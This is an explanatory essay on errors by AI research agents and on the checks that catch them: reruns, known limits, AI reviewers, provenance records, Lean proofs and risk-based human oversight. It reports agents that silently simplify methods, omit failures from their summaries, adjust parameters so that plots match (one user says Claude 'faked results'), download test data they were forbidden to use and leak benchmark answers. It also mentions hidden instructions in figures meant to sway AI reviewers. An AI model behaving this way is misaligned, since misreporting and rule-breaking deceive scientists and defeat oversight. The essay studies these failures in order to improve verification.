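Sometimes an agent replaces a difficult step with an easier one and doesn't mention it. Claude did this with the correction factor, and GPT-5 did it in the fusion project that Emami and colleagues describe. The easier step still produces the kind of number or curve expected at that point in the paper.

*Beyond Execution* (2026) introduces the term "methodological hallucinations" for silent departures from the experiment an agent was supposed to run. The agent might simplify the method, complete only part of the experiment, or run it with too little data or computing power to support the conclusion. Tests that only check whether the code ran can't detect any of these departures.

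In chemistry, information can also disappear when an agent passes a molecule from one program to another. The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) lists lost stereochemistry, missing hydrogen atoms and unit errors among the common problems. Stereochemistry distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image, which can have very different effects in the body. If an agent drops the symbols that record stereochemistry, the remaining text still describes a valid molecule, so the next program accepts it.

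Agents also leave out checks. The survival analysis in the eye study assumes that each factor's effect stays proportionally the same over time. None of the original runs tested this assumption, and only one mentioned it. When Wu and colleagues later asked for diagnostic tests, the agent ran them successfully in 17 of 18 runs.

Those later tests also showed that the published human analysis, which had passed review at a medical journal, violated the assumption. The agents had unknowingly copied this weakness. An evaluation that treats human work as the correct answer will miss errors that people and agents share.

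### Selective reporting

Readers of a paper see only what its author chose to include, so they usually see no sign that something is missing. The uncertainty band without its hard component looked like any other, only narrower, which made the prediction seem more precise than it was.

One of Wu and colleagues' runs crashed because the code treated vision as a set of categories instead of a continuous number. The agent fixed the problem and reran the analysis, but left the crash and the change out of its summary. Anyone trying to reproduce the result from the original script would have got an error message. This omission was fairly harmless, but the agents in InnovationEval did something worse when they glossed over their repeated training runs.

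### Early errors that later steps inherit

Once Claude had copied the wrong factorisation formula, it could do every later step correctly and still get the wrong answer. Inherited errors like this are hard to spot because a reviewer who checks the later steps one at a time will find that each follows from the one before.

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that asked whether a molecule had known side effects on the liver and bile ducts. The case apparently comes from Yu and colleagues' study, which contains a matching question. The agent had a tool for predicting side effects, which required the molecule's SMILES code, a line of text that describes its structure. But the agent typed the label "SMILES:" in front of the code, and the tool rejected the input as invalid. A second tool, which tidies up such codes, rejected it for the same reason.

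The agent took this to mean something was wrong with the code itself. It gave up on the specialised tools and asked a general language model about a compound with "isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures". The model replied with a long, cautious discussion of possible toxicity, and the agent wrongly concluded that the answer was yes.

The description the agent gave the general model was also wrong. The code stands for two drugs, timolol and brinzolamide, which doctors combine in eye drops for glaucoma, and neither contains an isothiazolone. The stray label led to a wrong description, which led to an answer about the wrong molecule.

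Two tools had issued warnings, but a user who saw only the final "yes" wouldn't have known. Scientists can miss an error this way even when it is obvious inside the harness.

The example is not typical. A chemistry expert examined the agent's 102 errors on specialised tasks like this one and attributed more than 99% of them to tools that failed or returned wrong results. GPT-4o is also very old, and a current model would probably notice the stray label.

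*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) gives a more recent example, in which an agent predicts the wrong product of a reaction and then looks up that product's properties. When the results don't make sense, the agent repeats the lookups instead of reconsidering the product. The paper promotes a different kind of language model that is supposed to revise its earlier choices more easily, so its writers had an incentive to pick a striking failure.

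In drug discovery, an inherited error could waste a lot of work. *Mozi* (2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses the wrong isoform, or variant, of a protein as a drug target. The agent might then use hours of computing time to find molecules that really do bind to the chosen protein, even though that protein has nothing to do with the disease. *Mozi* argues that errors multiply from stage to stage in this way, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

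In one run of the eye study, an error affected the conclusions. The agent used Python instead of R, the language of the original analysis, and divided the patients' histories into too many intervals. This produced 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The model's concordance, which measures how well it ranks patients by outcome, rose from 0.749 to 0.867. A perfect score is 1, so the mistake made the analysis look more successful.

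The same run got the direction of another effect backwards, with eyes that had better vision at the start keeping good vision for a shorter time. The agent called this paradoxical but still interpreted it confidently, whereas an eye doctor would probably have suspected an error in the code.

### How small error rates add up

Long projects give silent errors many chances to occur. If each of $n$ steps has a probability $p$ of containing one, and the errors are independent, the probability that every step is right is

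$$P = (1-p)^n.$$

An agent with a 1% chance of making a silent error in each task would complete a 102-task project without any such error only about 36% of the time ($0.99^{102} \approx 0.36$).

If a check catches a share $c$ of the errors and someone corrects them, the chance that an error remains in a given step falls from $p$ to $p(1-c)$. A check that catches 80% of errors reduces this chance from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance that all 102 steps are free of errors is then $0.998^{102} \approx 0.82$.

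| Chance of a silent error in each step | All 102 steps right, no check | With a check that catches 80% | With a check that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 36% | 82% | 95% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 36% | 77% |

The 1% rate is only an illustration. Schwartz didn't count errors per task, but the serious ones described above would alone put Claude's rate closer to 5%. At that rate, a paper would still be more likely than not to contain an error, even if a check caught 80% of them.

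However, errors aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can affect many steps, as when Claude kept returning to textbook conventions. This clustering can increase the chance that a project has no errors. In the extreme case, one project in a hundred might have every step wrong while the other 99 have no errors. The average chance of error per step would still be 1%, but 99% of the projects would be error-free, compared with 36% if errors were independent.

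Separate checks can miss the same errors if they rest on the same misunderstanding. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 4% of errors get past both, and adding the second reviewer raises the chance of an error-free project from 82% to 96%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the chance stays at 82%, but the scientist is more confident in the result.

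Schwartz had mixed results from having models check each other's work. GPT and Claude caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. But in a few cases Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms. None of them seemed able to apply a standard subtraction convention correctly, and they couldn't resolve a stray log(4π). Schwartz had been treating agreement among all three as a good sign, and it was, but it didn't guarantee that a result was correct.

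Repeating an analysis with the same model is an even weaker check. A researcher who ran the eye analysis three times in the agent's coding mode would have got 5,794 eyes every time, because all three runs made the same mistake at the boundary. The identical results would have looked like strong confirmation.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. It counts a wrong axis label and a wrong factorisation formula as one error each, although the label takes a moment to fix and the factorisation formula can mean redoing most of the project. In a long project, it therefore makes sense to check the first few steps much more closely than the rest.

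### Honest mistakes and results shaped to please

Schwartz writes that Claude "faked results" in the hope that he wouldn't notice, which is a much more serious charge than carelessness. Unlike an honest mistake, a result shaped to please the user depends on what the user seems to want. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent the same data several times, changing only what the user appears to expect, and seeing whether the answer changes. Neither Schwartz nor Wu and colleagues ran such a test, so the evidence is indirect.

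Most of the errors in the eye study look like honest mistakes. Wu and colleagues asked the model about the original paper in separate sessions, and it could give the published cohort size of 5,978 and the hazard ratio of 1.43. Yet in its analyses it reported 5,794 eyes and, in one run, a hazard ratio of 1.329. If it had been trying to match the published results, it could have come much closer. Its written results also matched the output of its code in nearly every run, including when that output was wrong. But the model may have found the published figures through a web search, and it may not have recognised the dataset while it was working.

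The stray label in the chemistry study was surely honest as well. Nobody had hinted that the answer should be yes.

In the physics project, however, Claude's adjustments made the plots agree and the curve smoother, whereas random mistakes should make some plots better and others worse. Schwartz also found that after he had pushed Claude to think hard about something for a while, it would give the answer he seemed to want, even if it couldn't justify it. This is the strongest sign that Claude shaped its results toward what he wanted, though it rests on one user's impression.

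Claude's apparent confessions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that tends to tell users what they want to hear will also tend to agree when they accuse it of cheating. When Schwartz challenged the simplified code, for example, Claude replied, "You're absolutely right—I cheated!" The adjusted parameters in the files leave no doubt about what Claude did, but its explanation of why it did so deserves much less trust.

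Shaping doesn't require an intention to deceive either. A model may have learned in training that people approve of finished work with plots that match, and so produce more of it. Claude could even have dropped the hard variations because it sincerely but wrongly judged them unrealistic. Dropping them was unacceptable because Schwartz had asked for them and Claude didn't mention leaving them out.

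An honest mistake often leaves a trace, such as a factor of 2 that makes theory and simulation disagree. If the agent then shapes the result by adjusting a parameter to remove the disagreement, the mistake remains, but the scientist loses the best clue to it. Shaping also makes the 82% calculated above too optimistic, because that figure holds only if the agent hasn't altered the results the check relies on.

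Better models will probably make fewer honest mistakes, since they know more physics and write better code. But they may not manipulate fewer results, because a more capable model can also produce a more convincing plot.

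## Whether checking can keep up with what agents produce

Schwartz found Claude's errors because he could have done the calculation himself and was willing to spend hours checking it. Scientists who leave most of their work to agents will gradually lose the ability to do it themselves, and the more agents produce, the less time there is to check each result. Engineers ran into much the same problem in factories and cockpits decades ago.

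### Why people are poor monitors

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate a plant because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, mainly watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong. Both tasks require skills that operators learned by running the plant by hand, and those skills fade without practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have had that practice.

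People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Even the highly motivated can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late, much as Claude hid its errors by adjusting parameters until the plots matched. And if a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, a human monitor has little basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

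Plant operators may have only seconds to react, but a scientist can stop, rerun an analysis or ask a colleague. Scientists' skills and attention still fade, though, so one of Bainbridge's remedies might suit laboratories. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift. Scientists could similarly do an occasional analysis without an agent.

People also tend to accept a machine's answer even when they have good information against it, a habit called automation bias. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and then with an AI estimate in view. The experts gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when those estimates matched their own initial mistakes. If that is typical, a result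 shaped to please the scientist will be especially hard to catch. Explanations may not help either. In another experiment the paper describes, they made people accept more AI recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

### How many errors people catch

Researchers can measure how well people check work by planting errors in it and counting how many they find. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) did this with a paper about a project their research system had carried out. They inserted false statements about the results and gave eight reviewers an hour each. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code; one found a single planted error, and the other three found none. The other four could also question an audit agent, a model with access to everything the system had recorded, and they found an average of 3.5 planted errors each.

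Eight people is a very small sample, and the test may have been unfair to the reviewers without an audit agent. Some of the false statements may have contradicted only the system's logs, which those reviewers didn't have. They also reported 20 problems that weren't among the planted errors, and some of those may have been real.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when a rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. The false alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 ratings were wrong, for example, the experts would catch 22 of them but object to 95 correct ratings, so fewer than one objection in five would be justified.

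Better displays of an agent's work don't necessarily make the people checking it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With an ordinary log of the agent's steps, people missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

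The largest experiment used real errors instead of planted ones. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science paper and look for coding errors. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, compared with 91% for teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant and 37% for teams that let ChatGPT lead. Teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than AI-assisted teams.

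These events took place in 2024, so they are poor evidence of what today's agents can do. They may still be evidence that people look less carefully when they have an assistant. In Queen and colleagues' test, AI help had the opposite effect, though their audit agent was a much newer model and could search a complete record of the project.

Checking also takes work that is easy to overlook. Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists use Claude Science on their own tissue images. Claude made 75 charts and images, none of them interactive. Four of the biologists switched to a separate image viewer, 17 times in all, to look at the actual cells. One biologist got a working view of the data 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

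### Rerunning code and testing known cases

Some checks depend much less on human attention than others. Ding and colleagues rank checks by strength, with formal proof first, followed by tests a computer can run and physical measurements. Human judgement is near the bottom, along with a model's own assessment.

The simplest check is to *rerun the code* on the same data and compare the output with the paper. This catches invented results, missing files and numbers that someone changed afterwards. It can't catch a mistake in the code itself, such as the wrong boundary in the eye study.

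Rerunning an experiment exactly also requires the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released their seeds or a record of each run. Human scientists' results are often hard to reproduce too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

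Agents could make this kind of checking much more common. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of the papers. They also report that automated checkers caught nearly all planted execution failures when they had the logs, but were worse at noticing when the code didn't do what the paper described.

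A *known limit* is a special case with an answer that scientists already know. For example, a formula for a ball falling through air should give the textbook result for a vacuum when the air density is zero. Scientists also routinely check that the units match and that the subgroups of patients add up to the total. Unlike a rerun, these tests can reveal mistakes in the code, because they compare the result with something outside it. But a known-limit test misses any mistake that has no effect in the special case, like the one Claude made with its correction factor. A scientist therefore needs several tests that would fail for different reasons.

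### Asking a second model

A second model can read a paper in minutes and look for faults that nobody thought to test for. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting something false.

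AI audits may be generally weak at catching omissions. In another test, Queen and colleagues deleted a warning that an agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three AI audits missed the deletion, although the evidence was still in the agent's files. This is worrying because omission is one way agents make their results look better.

The share of errors caught also varies widely between models. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best reviewers caught 71% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Two freely available models trained specifically to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% in either field.

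Combining reviewers also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured false alarms for an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them, so about one in six was a false alarm. In a separate test, the checker caught 60% of planted mistakes.

The main danger is that models share mistakes, as Schwartz discovered when three of them missed the same terms. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine model judges was worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula gives an idea of how much their errors must have overlapped. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judges are worth

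$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For nine judges to be worth two, $\rho$ must be about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.3. It would help much more to add a judge that makes different mistakes, such as a person or a program that runs the code.

Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. In *No. 036*, a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) describes published figures with hidden instructions to give the paper a good review.

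### Records that connect each number to its source

If a paper reports that a model is 86% accurate, a reader should be able to find the file containing that figure, the code that produced it and the step at which the agent ran the code. Such a record can reveal numbers that an agent invented, altered or copied from the wrong version, but it doesn't show whether the calculation itself was correct.

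Queen and colleagues tested how much good records help AI auditors find false claims. They took 50 claims from each of three research systems, falsified half and asked the auditors to identify the false ones. They scored the auditors with F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of accusations that were right and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the records from Queen and colleagues' own system, which are organised by round and by step, and 0.268 with the report alone.

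Audits can miss errors even when all the files are available, if the files are hard to search. Queen and colleagues changed a figure in one Kosmos claim from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits caught the change. They attribute this to the most obvious file, which didn't contain the true value but pointed to another file that did. They have an interest in showing that their own records are better, but the explanation is plausible.

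Their records also showed that an agent developing a model of protein mutations had seriously violated its instructions by downloading the data reserved for the final test. An audit agent identified the round in which this happened. The researchers kept the earlier work by restoring the project to its state at the end of round 5, then blocked the relevant websites and continued from there.

Records can also show who made each decision. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message from three experiments in which one scientist and a team of agents mapped how tiny crystals pack together. More than one participant was involved in 59–68% of error corrections, and about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input. Language models did most of the sorting behind these figures, though people and other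 models checked samples. A scientist who has to answer for a result could use such a record to see which decisions no person looked at.

### Plans fixed in advance and independent replication

An analysis can contain no errors and still be untrustworthy. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents with opposing personas that reached opposite conclusions on four research questions. Three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics examined 40 of the analyses without knowing that an AI had done them. For 31 of the analyses, at least two reviewers found no major methodological error. The agents had reached different answers by making different but defensible choices, such as which cases to include, so a reviewer who saw only one analysis would have had no reason to object.

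Scientists can guard against this by fixing the analysis plan in advance, as Gao and colleagues did when they froze their definitions. But a fixed plan doesn't help if it's a bad one, and agents don't always follow it, as the eye study showed. An agent could try 50 analyses in secret and then register the best one as its plan, so scientists may need to withhold the data until the plan is final. Another option is to have the agent run every reasonable version of the analysis, which would take a person far too long, and report the whole range of answers.

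*Independent replication* means that other researchers repeat the study with new data. It can catch a lucky result, a broken instrument or an unusual group of patients, none of which would show up in the original records. But it is the slowest check, particularly in a laboratory, and it is less independent if both teams use the same model. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that agents can reproduce shared systematic errors, so two separate laboratories could make the same mistake.

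### Formal proof in Lean

Mathematicians can check proofs by computer. In Lean, a person or an agent writes the theorem, the definitions and every step of the proof in a precise language. A small program then confirms that each step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether the proof has a hundred lines or ten million, and whether or not its author is trustworthy.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. If someone accidentally defined prime numbers to include 1, Lean would correctly verify theorems about the wrong set of numbers. Torres reports that in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication, the formal version didn't match the stated theorem. People therefore still have to read the statement and definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

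Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much work Lean can save. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), and Lean's community certified it the day after its release. No group of human referees could have read it in that time. But checking a proof doesn't explain it. Torres describes GRH Polymath, a project in which mathematicians are organising to extract a readable argument from a proof of the generalised hypothesis that has been verified but that nobody yet understands.

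Other sciences can use Lean for only part of their work. Lean could have checked many of the steps in Schwartz's derivation once someone had formalised them, but it couldn't have confirmed that his formula described real particles.

### What happened when 936 agents checked one another

The broadest test of agents as checkers is the experiment with 936 agents from 35 laboratories. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for preprints, led the study, and Markus Buehler of MIT was among its senior authors. According to Maier, people provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the agents' experiments trained or examined small language models, which made checking unusually easy because anyone could test a result by running code.

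The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 agents publicly corrected their own claims a total of 32 times, often within hours. Agents there got as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, which probably made it easier for them to correct themselves.

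Agents that only read the papers were much worse at checking. One laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The journal's editor, itself an agent, said that text-only reviewers "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those openly mentioned the limitation.

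When the reviewers stopped working during a credit outage, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers was looking them up in the answer key. Soon after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was no longer statistically significant.

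A guest editor later turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data. About half of the criticisms that reviewers had called major (77 of 156) overturned the paper's main conclusion, but so did a fifth of the minor ones (24 of 120). A text-only review can therefore provide a useful list of things to test, but its severity ratings are unreliable.

The agents were also poor at interpreting correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" in an AI system's ability to improve itself.

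Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) emphasises that the agents also had few new ideas. In continual learning, which concerns how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, only 20% of the agents' 125 studies introduced a new method, phenomenon or other concept, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty. In a fairer comparison with ordinary preprints, two Gemini models scored the human papers only 0.39 points higher for novelty, out of 10. They scored the agents' papers two points higher for rigour, although the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory.

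These results suggest that agents can do much of the checking if the work comes with code and data. A journal that only asks a model to read each manuscript would get reviews for a few cents but miss many of the faults an agent could find by running the code.

### More papers than reviewers can read

Peer review depends on volunteers, whose number doesn't grow just because papers become easier to write. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite early measurements in which researchers who appeared to use generative AI posted 36–60% more preprints. Some of that difference may exist because productive researchers are more likely to use AI.

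The increase at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is larger. Its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November, compared with about 800 in earlier years. If each paper needs three reviews, the committee needs about 2,600 more reviews than before.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a careless paper can damage its authors' reputations even if the committee rejects it. Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

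The video is probably the most interesting rule, because it tests whether a person understands the paper, which neither Lean nor an AI reviewer can do. But someone has to watch it, and an author can rehearse an explanation. The five-paper limit can stop only the most prolific authors, and submissions doubled despite it. Theoretical computer science also has an advantage over most fields, including medicine, because authors could in principle have Lean check their proofs before a reviewer reads them.

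Another approach is to make authors supply reviews. Torres describes MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server for AI agents, where an agent can publish only after earning credits for reviews that an editor considers adequate. The supply of reviews therefore grows with the number of papers. But having more reviews doesn't make them more independent if most of the reviewers run on similar models, so the journal tries to choose each panel from different model families.

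### Approving every step or only the risky ones

Within a single project, a scientist can save time by checking some steps more closely than others. A step deserves approval in advance if a mistake would do serious damage, be hard to undo or affect much of the later work. Examples include using up a tissue sample, defining the main outcome and dividing the data into training and test sets. Trying another statistical model usually doesn't need approval, as long as the agent records it. Some software companies already ship low-risk changes without human review.

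In an astronomy project by Queen and colleagues, for example, an astrophysicist and a system of AI agents spent 16 rounds developing a model that estimates how far away galaxies are. The astrophysicist directed each round, and the agents then carried out up to ten steps, or at most 160 in total.

Suppose choosing the direction takes 15 minutes per round, or four hours in total. Carefully checking a step takes 30 minutes and catches 80% of errors, while a quick look takes five minutes and catches 20%. Suppose also that 20 of the 160 steps are risky and that 5% of all steps contain an error, so there is one error in a risky step and seven in routine ones. Under risk-based oversight, the scientist carefully checks the 20 risky steps before the agent continues, and later checks a random tenth of the other 140.

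| Approach | Scientist's hours | Times the agent must wait | Errors left in risky steps | Errors left in routine steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check of every step | 84 | 176 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Quick approval of every step | 17 | 176 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Risk-based oversight | 21 | 36 | 0.2 | 6.4 |

Risk-based oversight leaves as few errors in the risky steps as carefully checking everything, and it takes a quarter of the time. Quick approval takes slightly less time but leaves four times as many errors in those steps. It also delays the project more, since if the scientist takes an hour on average to respond, the agent waits more than a week in total, compared with a day and a half under risk-based oversight.

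The numbers are assumptions, and 80% is generous given that the experts in *EduPanel* caught 44%. Risk-based oversight also leaves most routine errors uncorrected. That may be acceptable if the errors only affect a chart's labels, but not if dozens of them add up to a wrong conclusion.

There is little direct evidence on how well such arrangements work. In the protein project, Queen and colleagues compared a run in which a scientist chose the hypotheses between rounds with one without human direction. The directed run's predictions had a median correlation of 0.551 with the measured effects of mutations, compared with 0.531 for the undirected run. But the directed run also used a stronger model for most of its coding, which may explain the difference.

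The biggest risk is putting a step in the wrong category. In a genetics project, their system grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" ended up in one family. Grouping genes might have looked like a routine step, but the mistake undermined the whole round's conclusion. In the example above, a serious error in a supposedly routine step would be caught only 8% of the time (a tenth of the steps times 80%). The random checks are therefore most useful for finding which kinds of step belong on the risky list. If they turn up a serious error, the scientist can go back through similar steps and require approval for them in future.
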